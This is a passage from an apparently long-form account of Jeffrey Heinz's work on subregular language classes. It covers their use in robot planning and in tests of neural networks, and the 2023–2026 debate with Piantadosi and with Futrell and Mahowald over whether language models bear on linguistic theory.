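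Jane Chandlee, Rémi Eyraud and Heinz defined one in 2014, the input strictly local functions. In these, what the transducer writes at each step depends only on the last *k* symbols of the input, for some fixed *k*. The exact definition uses the "tails" of a beginning *x*, which are everything the function can still do after reading *x*:

tails(*x*) = {(*y*, *v*) : *f*(*xy*) = *uv*},

where *u* is the longest beginning shared by the outputs of all inputs that start with *x*. A function is input strictly local with window *k* if any two beginnings with the same last *k* − 1 symbols have the same tails.

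Final devoicing needs a window of two symbols, so the transducer never has to remember more than one. Given *hund*, it writes *h*, *u* and *n* as it reads them. When it reads *d*, it writes nothing, because the word may be over. If it is, the transducer writes *t*. If an *e* follows, as in *hunde*, it writes *de*. By contrast, no fixed window is large enough for a rule that changes a sibilant to match an earlier one at any distance.

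The learner receives pairs of stored and pronounced forms. It builds a tree from the stored forms, attaches each piece of output as early as possible, and merges states that share their last *k* − 1 input symbols. Chandlee, Eyraud and Heinz proved that, for any given *k*, the learner identifies every such function in the limit, in polynomial time and from a characteristic sample of polynomial size. It needs no examples of wrong pronunciations. They demonstrated it on artificial corpora built for the purpose, so the demonstration did not show that a real vocabulary contains enough examples. Children also hear only the pronounced forms, a problem Heinz is now working on with Chandlee and Jardine.

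In *Strict Locality and Phonological Maps* (2018), Chandlee and Heinz reported that about 95% of the individual processes in P-base, a database of several thousand sound patterns, are input strictly local. This is impressive coverage for such a small class. But the figure counts database entries, so a common local process is counted once for every language that has it. Long-distance harmony, however rare, is not input strictly local.

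### Robots

To let robots plan in unfamiliar surroundings, Tanner and Heinz treated the surroundings as an opponent in a game and the opponent's moves as strings from an unknown language. A robot could then learn the opponent's grammar from its moves, just as a phonotactic learner infers the rules for sound sequences from words.

In *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference* (2015), Jie Fu, Tanner, Heinz and colleagues used the example of a robot that had to visit the rooms of a small apartment while an adversary opened and closed the doors. A rule the robot did not know limited which doors the adversary could keep shut at the same time. The robot recorded the moves it saw, updated its grammar of the adversary's behavior, and recomputed its strategy. Once it had seen enough moves, its grammar matched the real rule, and it could plan as well as if it had known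 the rule from the start.

The method guarantees success if the real rule belongs to the class the learner can identify, the robot sees a characteristic sample, and the task is possible. The first condition matters most outside the laboratory, where no one has chosen the environment's rules to fit the learner.

### Tests for neural networks

Because the subregular classes are exactly defined, researchers can also use them to test what kind of pattern a neural network fails to learn. In *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017), Enes Avcu, Chihiro Shibata and Heinz trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read a string one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward, on six strictly local and strictly piecewise languages, with RPNI as a baseline. One kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has extra machinery to hold information over long stretches, so it should have done well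 on the strictly piecewise languages. It generally did worse on them than on the strictly local ones, and a simple recurrent network beat it on the most complex of the strictly piecewise languages.

Six languages are too few to support a general conclusion. Van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, including Heinz, built 1,800 languages from 16 classes for *MLRegTest* (2023) and used algorithms to check that each belonged to its intended class and to no simpler one. They could not rely on randomly generated automata, because about 88% of those they generated were strictly local.

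For each language they made training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings, half in the language and half outside it. They also made four test sets, two with strings no longer than the training strings and two with longer strings. In each case, one set was random and the other was adversarial. An adversarial set consists of pairs of strings that differ by a single edit, only one of which is in the language. For example, if *s* may not come before *ʃ*, "sotos" and "sotoʃ" would make such a pair.

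They trained 21,600 networks. Guessing would give 50%, and the average accuracies were:

| Test strings | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| No longer than in training | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| Longer than in training | 88.8% | 73.4% |

The adversarial strings lowered the networks' scores by about 15 points, while the extra length lowered them by only about 5. A network can therefore seem to have learned a rule when it has learned something that only resembles the rule on most strings.

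The networks were least accurate, at 77.0%, on languages that require counting in cycles, such as "an even number of *a*'s", a kind of pattern that human languages lack. But accuracy did not fall steadily as the classes became more powerful. It averaged 86.2% on strictly local languages and 81.6% on strictly piecewise ones, and was highest, at 88.4%, on the star-free languages, a large class that contains nearly all the others in the benchmark. Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that their 30 star-free examples were unusually easy. The size of the automaton predicted accuracy only weakly, and the even-number rule was among the hard ones even though it needs just two states.

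The gated recurrent unit (GRU) scored highest, at 90.6%. The transformer, the design behind large language models, scored 82.6%, although it had many times more parameters. All the networks were tiny by present standards, with at most about 1.1 million parameters, and none was trained on strings shorter than 20 symbols. Other researchers had trained recurrent networks on shorter strings and found that these networks could learn to count in cycles.

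State merging can still compete with neural networks when data are scarce, but its accuracy varies widely between tasks. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (2026) compared RPNI with state-space models, a newer kind of recurrent network. On the "load_balancer" benchmark, RPNI reached 100% accuracy from 5,000 samples, while the network reached 74.2% from 8.1 million. On another benchmark, RPNI reached 21.1% and the network 98.2%.

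### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

Theorists now understand much better what transformers can do with such languages. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) summarises proofs that transformers that store numbers with finite precision, as real hardware does, recognise only subregular classes of languages. Which class they recognise depends on their design. Recurrent networks, by contrast, can recognise every regular language.

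*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gave the first complete description of the regular languages that transformers can not only represent but also learn from short strings and apply to long ones. All of them can be built from languages of matched brackets with a fixed maximum depth. The team tested the description by training small transformers on 125 languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond that length for languages that fit the description, but soon collapsed for the others.

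This class only partly overlaps with Heinz's. It contains every strictly piecewise language, so a transformer should be able to handle Navajo-style sibilant harmony at any length. But it leaves out some tier-based strictly local languages, such as the one whose rule is that the last *a* or *b* in a string must be an *a*, however many *c*'s follow. With *a* and *b* on the tier, a window of two is enough to state that rule. The class also excludes counting in cycles, which fits the low scores on the older benchmark.

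Larger models still have this difficulty. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested how well networks track the values of variables through a long series of updates, at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its first value. At the second it can receive a new value, at the third an amount can be added to its current value, and at the fourth two variables can swap values.

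Networks with 275 million parameters were trained on inputs of up to 256 updates and tested on inputs of up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design, generalised perfectly on the first three levels. Transformers did not, even on the easiest level, which lies inside the class Yang and colleagues described. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because they tested strings only ten times longer than the training strings, and for each language they searched for the best settings and reported the best successful run.

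The same benchmark tested four commercial models: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All of them did well on the first two levels, but on the other two their performance fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, the word-sized pieces in which such models read text.

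## Why does he say that language models do not refute linguistic theory?

Generative linguistics, the tradition Noam Chomsky began, explains language by explicit mental grammars. Many generative linguists think that children are born with part of the grammar. Their best-known argument is the poverty of the stimulus, which holds that the language children are exposed to is too limited to explain what they learn unless the hypotheses they consider are already constrained.

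The standard example is about forming questions. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, an English speaker moves one "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short questions like "Is the dog hungry?" might guess that the first "is" moves, which would give "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, so it depends on the sentence's structure rather than its word order. Chomsky took the example to show that children start out expecting rules based on structure.

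### Piantadosi's claim

Steven Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argued that language models have overturned this reasoning. ChatGPT formed the accordion question correctly for him, though nobody had built sentence structure into it and it was trained mostly to predict the next word. Generative linguists had claimed that learners need certain innate principles, and some had claimed that mathematics proved it. Language models start without those principles and still produce fluent, grammatical text, and one such learner is enough to show that learning does not require them.

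He also argued that trained models are themselves theories of language. Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens with distance *r* or with its square. The physicist can write one equation that covers both possibilities,

*F*(*r*, α) = α · (1/*r*) + (1 − α) · (1/*r*²),

and find the α that best fits the measurements. A value near 0 supports the inverse-square law, so fitting the parameter amounts to choosing a theory. Training a network does the same with billions of parameters, though it is then hard to read off which theory has won. Piantadosi added that a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests, while generative linguists had apparently not entered a grammar of their own.

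### Unknown biases

Heinz had already answered a milder version of this claim in 2019. The linguist Joe Pater had called for a closer union of linguistics and neural network research, a call that Linzen (2019) supported. Pater also thought that neural networks threatened the learnability argument for a rich innate grammar. Jonathan Rawski and Heinz replied in "No free lunch in linguistics or machine learning" that a learner whose bias is unknown still has one. The title refers to theorems showing that no learner outperforms any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, so a network that learns language well must have biases that suit language.

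*Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) makes the same point against an early draft of Piantadosi's chapter, citing a 2020 experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni. Several kinds of network were trained on a small dataset that fitted both a rule based on structure and one based on linear order. Transformers, and LSTMs with attention, apparently inferred the structural rule, while LSTMs without attention and convolutional networks inferred the linear one. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from the networks.

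Piantadosi agreed in a postscript that every learner has biases. He maintained that language models' biases are weak and look nothing like the symbolic principles Chomsky proposed.

### How much a child hears

Kodner and colleagues begin the first of their four arguments by comparing how much language children and language models learn from. Children hear at most about ten million words a year, and most know fewer than a thousand words at around age three, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on 300 billion tokens. At ten million a year, a child would need 30,000 years to hear that many.

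The second premise comes from learning theory. No algorithm can learn every computable pattern from every kind of representative data with a feasible amount of time and data. Gold's theorem is one result of this type. A solvable learning problem must therefore have a narrower range of patterns, a narrower range of data the learner has to handle, or looser limits on time and data. Kodner and colleagues concluded that because children have limited time and data, they must choose from a restricted set of hypotheses, as Heinz's phonotactic learners do.

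Piantadosi had cited a 2007 proof by Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi that seems to show the opposite. Their ideal learner finds the right grammar among all computable ones from positive examples alone. Kodner and colleagues pointed out that the proof covers only data generated by a certain kind of computable random process. Gold himself had proved in 1967 that restricting the data in a similar way makes all computable languages learnable. Kodner and colleagues also noted that the proof lets the learner perform calculations that no computer can carry out.

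The first condition may be realistic, because parents do not choose sentences to mislead a child. The second is a more serious problem, because a proof about a learner that could never exist does not show that children can learn without restrictions. Chater and Vitányi themselves left open how quickly a real learner could succeed.

Piantadosi replied that choosing from a huge set of hypotheses need not require huge amounts of data, since each bit of information can halve the set of likely ones. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones. He and a colleague had also built a learner that searched a huge space of programs and found key grammatical computations from very little data. This is consistent with the theorems, which concern learners that must succeed on every pattern in a class. A learner that tries simple patterns first can find those quickly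 and take impossibly long to find the rest. Trying simple patterns first is also a bias, so the two sides disagree mainly about what kind of bias children have.

### Is the bias specific to language?

Engineers might add biases to future networks, and Kodner and colleagues asked what these could be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar", Chomsky's name for innate knowledge of grammar. Piantadosi called this deeply mistaken. He wrote that everyone agrees that learning language requires some principles, and that the dispute is over whether they are innate, specific to language and of the form Chomsky described.

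Piantadosi is right about this. Learning theory shows that a learner needs a restriction, but not where the restriction comes from. A child who attends only to short runs of adjacent sounds might do so because of an innate grammar or a general limit on memory. Kodner and colleagues therefore defend a modest version of the poverty of the stimulus, which they say is not tied to any particular theory of language.

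No known language requires its words to be palindromes, with the same sounds forwards and backwards. The linguist Roni Katzir offered this as a universal that language models do not explain. Piantadosi answered that children can learn mirror-image sequences in experiments, and that memory could explain why languages avoid them. But if children can learn such sequences outside language, the restriction could also be specific to language. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to test the same patterns inside and outside language, as the small Delaware project on visual patterns did.

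### Same behaviour, different mechanism

Kodner and colleagues also argue that two systems can behave alike but work differently. They borrowed an example from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin, in which two clocks look identical but one is digital and the other analogue. Someone who has seen inside only the digital clock cannot conclude that the other is digital too. Likewise, a model that predicts human behaviour is a good model of the mind only if there are independent reasons to think it works like a mind.

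They thought the evidence suggested that neural networks learn language differently from people. Networks learn by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network to adjust its connections, and neuroscientists consider this biologically implausible. GPT-3 could consult about 2,000 preceding tokens exactly, and people have no such memory. Networks also make different mistakes. Young children extend a regular pattern to an irregular verb, as in "feeled" for "felt", in roughly 5% to 10% of cases. They extend an irregular pattern to a regular verb, as in "wang" for the past tense of "wing", in only about 0.2% of cases in English. Neural networks have repeatedly failed to reproduce this asymmetry.

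Piantadosi answered a similar argument from Rawski and Lucie Baumont by pointing out that science is rarely deductive. If thermodynamics predicts how a steam engine will behave, that is a reason to believe thermodynamics, even though some other theory might have predicted the same. In Bayesian terms, let *H* be the hypothesis that people process language as the model does, and *E* the evidence that the two behave alike. Then

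*P*(*H* | *E*) / *P*(not *H* | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*H*) / *P*(not *H*)].

The evidence is strong if few other mechanisms could produce the behaviour, and nearly worthless if many could. Futrell and Mahowald, language scientists who work with these models, expect that few could. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they say they think different systems facing the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar solutions, as artificial networks and the visual system partly have. Resnik doubts this in *Are Language Models Models?* (2026). He compared language models with people at neuroscientist David Marr's three levels: what a system computes, the steps and representations it uses, and its physical form. He considers language models good tools, but found a weak case at every level for treating them as models of the mind.

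Even if Resnik is right, his point does not answer Piantadosi's argument about learning. An aeroplane does not show how birds fly, but it does refute the claim that flight requires feathers. A better reply to Piantadosi is that GPT-3 was trained on far more language than children hear. The claim he disputes is that children could not learn a language from the amount they hear unless their learning was constrained.

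### Prediction and explanation

Kodner and colleagues also denied that language models are theories. Ptolemy's astronomy at first predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's did, but Copernicus was closer to the explanation. They added that in Piantadosi's gravity example, the two candidate laws come from physics, and fitting α only chooses between them. Linguistic theory also makes predictions about languages in general. If agreement depends on structure, no language should make its verbs agree with the third noun in the sentence. A network that has learned English agreement provides no basis for that prediction.

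Piantadosi replied that some systems, such as stock markets, may never have an explanation simple enough for people to understand, and that language could be one of them. He also thought that generative explanations stop too soon, because nobody knows how a brain or a genome would encode their principles. This fair complaint also applies to Heinz's work, though less strongly. Heinz explains why certain sound patterns are absent by describing a learner that provably cannot acquire them, which goes further than listing their absence as a principle. But he has not shown how a brain would run that learner.

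The other half of the argument concerned secrecy. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, and companies keep changing their models, so other researchers could not replicate results or inspect the models. Even Llama 2, which Meta advertised as open, came with little information about its training data. The objection still applies to commercial models, but it is now weaker against the whole field because linguists can use other models. Futrell and Mahowald pointed to Pythia and OLMo, two families of models from non-profit organisations that publish their entire training process.

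Researchers have also got better at finding out what happens inside a model. They change part of its internal activity and observe how its output changes, which is better evidence of cause than a correlation is. Futrell and Mahowald cited several results from 2025:

- Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald found shared structure in how models process related English constructions, such as questions, in which a word appears away from its usual place.
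- Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found that models share representations of grammatical concepts across quite different languages.
- Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that a more realistic training objective led networks to a structural rule for forming questions. Earlier networks with the same training data had learned a rule based on word order.

These results make it hard to maintain that the models are black boxes, but they do not yet explain how a model uses grammar. Futrell and Mahowald warned that an overly flexible method can find structure that is not there, and they doubt that researchers will ever find a tidy linguistic algorithm inside a network. Shared structure also does not guarantee that a model generalises as humans do. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt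 reported that models treated evidence for a restriction in one construction as evidence against the same restriction in another.

### The leftmost noun

The last of the four arguments is that testing a model's grammar requires a theory of grammar. Kodner and colleagues showed what can go wrong with BLiMP, a widely used set of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

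Some of the pairs are meant to test whether a model can make a verb agree with a distant subject. But in two thirds of them the subject is right next to the verb, as in "Most legislatures haven't disliked children." In the remaining third another noun comes between them, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes." A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this one wrong, because "senators" is plural. But the subject is always the first noun in the sentence, so a model could get every pair right by matching the verb to the first noun, which requires no knowledge of sentence structure.

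A better test would include sentences in which both shortcuts fail, such as the last one here:

| Sentence | Leftmost noun | Nearest noun before the verb | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most legislatures haven't disliked children. | legislatures | legislatures | legislatures |
| A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes. | niece | senators | niece |
| During most elections, a niece of the senators hasn't slept. | elections | senators | niece |

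The same leftmost-noun rule solves one of BLiMP's tests of words like "herself", and GPT-2 scored 100% on that test. A model can get an almost perfect score on another of these tests by checking whether the word after the pronoun ends in *-ing*.

This shows that a high score cannot rule out the shortcuts, though, as Kodner and colleagues acknowledged, it does not prove that models use them. Futrell and Mahowald also want tighter controls, and noted that even a simple model that counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of BLiMP. But their own example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", has the same weakness, because a model could choose "are" by matching the verb to the leftmost noun, "keys".

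Both sides accept that a researcher has to know what a subject is to notice the problem. Futrell and Mahowald wrote that none of their work on language models would have been possible without linguistics, and Piantadosi credited Chomsky's tradition with discovering many of the sentence types that models now have to handle. The argument is a good reason to keep linguists, but a weaker defence of Chomsky's approach in particular, since someone who rejects innate grammar could write the same test.

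### Small models

Piantadosi thought that models need most of their training text to learn about meaning and the world, and cited a study in which models learned most features of syntax from 10 to 100 million words. He predicted that, with small changes to their design, models would learn from the amount of data a child gets. Kodner and colleagues doubted the study because it relied on BLiMP. They also doubted that engineers would put much effort into small models when larger ones kept performing better.

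They were right about the engineers, but linguists did not need them. Futrell and Mahowald estimated that training one of the small models common in linguistics uses about 36 cents of electricity. Linguists can therefore control exactly what is in a model's training text, remove a construction from it and test whether the model still learns that construction.

The main competition for such models is BabyLM, which began in 2023 and allows up to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age ten. English-speaking children master agreement and many of the other phenomena in the tests by three or four, with about a third as much input. BabyLM's organisers also included BLiMP among its tests, so a high score is open to the same doubt. In 2026 Futrell and Mahowald still treated it as an open question whether some structures are impossible for models to learn from a human amount of data.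 Kodner and colleagues' pessimism about research on small models looks mistaken, but their objection to how people measure its success still holds.

### The 2026 exchange

Futrell and Mahowald published their article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints major articles with responses from other researchers. They argued that language models are "model systems", like the animals biologists study to learn about people, and that these models show a learner can acquire much of language through gradual, statistical learning. They rejected both the view that the models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they make linguistic theory obsolete.

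Heinz and Rawski answered Futrell and Mahowald in a commentary called *You can't be neutral on a moving train*. They wrote that Futrell and Mahowald's "centrism is an illusion" and that it depends on misrepresenting other people as extremists. For instance, Futrell and Mahowald had cited Rawski and Baumont's one-page paper for the claim that neural networks can learn to approximate anything, but Heinz and Rawski say the paper does not contain that claim.

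Their main technical objection was to the idea of soft bias. A hard bias excludes some hypotheses completely, while a soft one only makes them less likely. In Bayesian terms, a learner who has seen data *d* judges a hypothesis *h* by

*P*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) · *P*(*h*).

A hard bias sets the prior probability *P*(*h*) of a hypothesis to zero, so no amount of data can make the learner adopt it. A soft bias might set it to one in a million, which about twenty bits of evidence can overcome. Heinz's strictly local learner has a hard bias, so it would never guess that words must have an even number of *b*'s, however many such words it heard. Futrell and Mahowald think that learners can manage with soft biases. Heinz and Rawski replied that neural networks, whose biases are supposedly soft, also have hard ones, including a fixed set of computable hypotheses and assumptions about how the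 data were sampled. They also argued that biases which Futrell and Mahowald call general to all kinds of learning are specific to particular networks and tasks.

In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald said that this makes the terms trivial, because every possible learner is limited to computable hypotheses and every learner's biases depend on its design. Researchers were surprised that these outer limits explain little of how large networks generalise, while the preferences inside the limits explain much more. Futrell and Mahowald's use of the terms is better, and it leaves a question that experiments can address. If people's biases are soft, people should be able to learn unattested sound patterns slowly or partially, as participants did with the first-last harmony rule in Avcu and Hestvik's experiment. But Heinz and Rawski are right that calling a bias soft explains nothing until someone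 specifies the bias and shows that it fits language.

Researchers can test networks for biases by training them on "impossible" languages, which break rules that all human languages seem to follow. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) concluded from earlier studies that models often learn these languages as well as real ones, and that those they learn less well are just more complex or random. Futrell and Mahowald disputed this reading of a 2024 study they had co-written, in which every impossible version of English was harder to learn than English. They added that people in a 2003 experiment learned an impossible variant of Italian about as well as real Italian. Heinz wants a theory of learning to explain why impossible languages are not found among human languages, and networks cannot explain this if they learn both kinds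 equally well. *MLRegTest* gave mixed evidence on whether unattested patterns are harder for networks to learn.

The exchange was sharpest over psychology. Heinz and Rawski suggested that Futrell and Mahowald wanted to turn linguistics into a niche within psychology, and quoted Paul Meehl's 1978 complaint that psychological theories come and go without building on one another. Futrell and Mahowald said the suggestion baffled them and called the remark a "sneering dismissal of an entire productive field". They cited a series of studies from 2018 to 2025 on how models handle displaced words, each of which refined or challenged earlier ones.

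Futrell and Mahowald also repeated that language models do not replace linguistic theories, and wrote that linguistics contains the best account anyone has of what speakers know. Heinz agrees with them on this, but they disagree about whether linguists have learned anything from the models yet. Heinz and Rawski wrote that language models have revealed virtually no new phenomena and explained nothing of theoretical significance. Futrell and Mahowald pointed to information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together, as a bias of neural networks that matches a real and previously neglected property of human languages.
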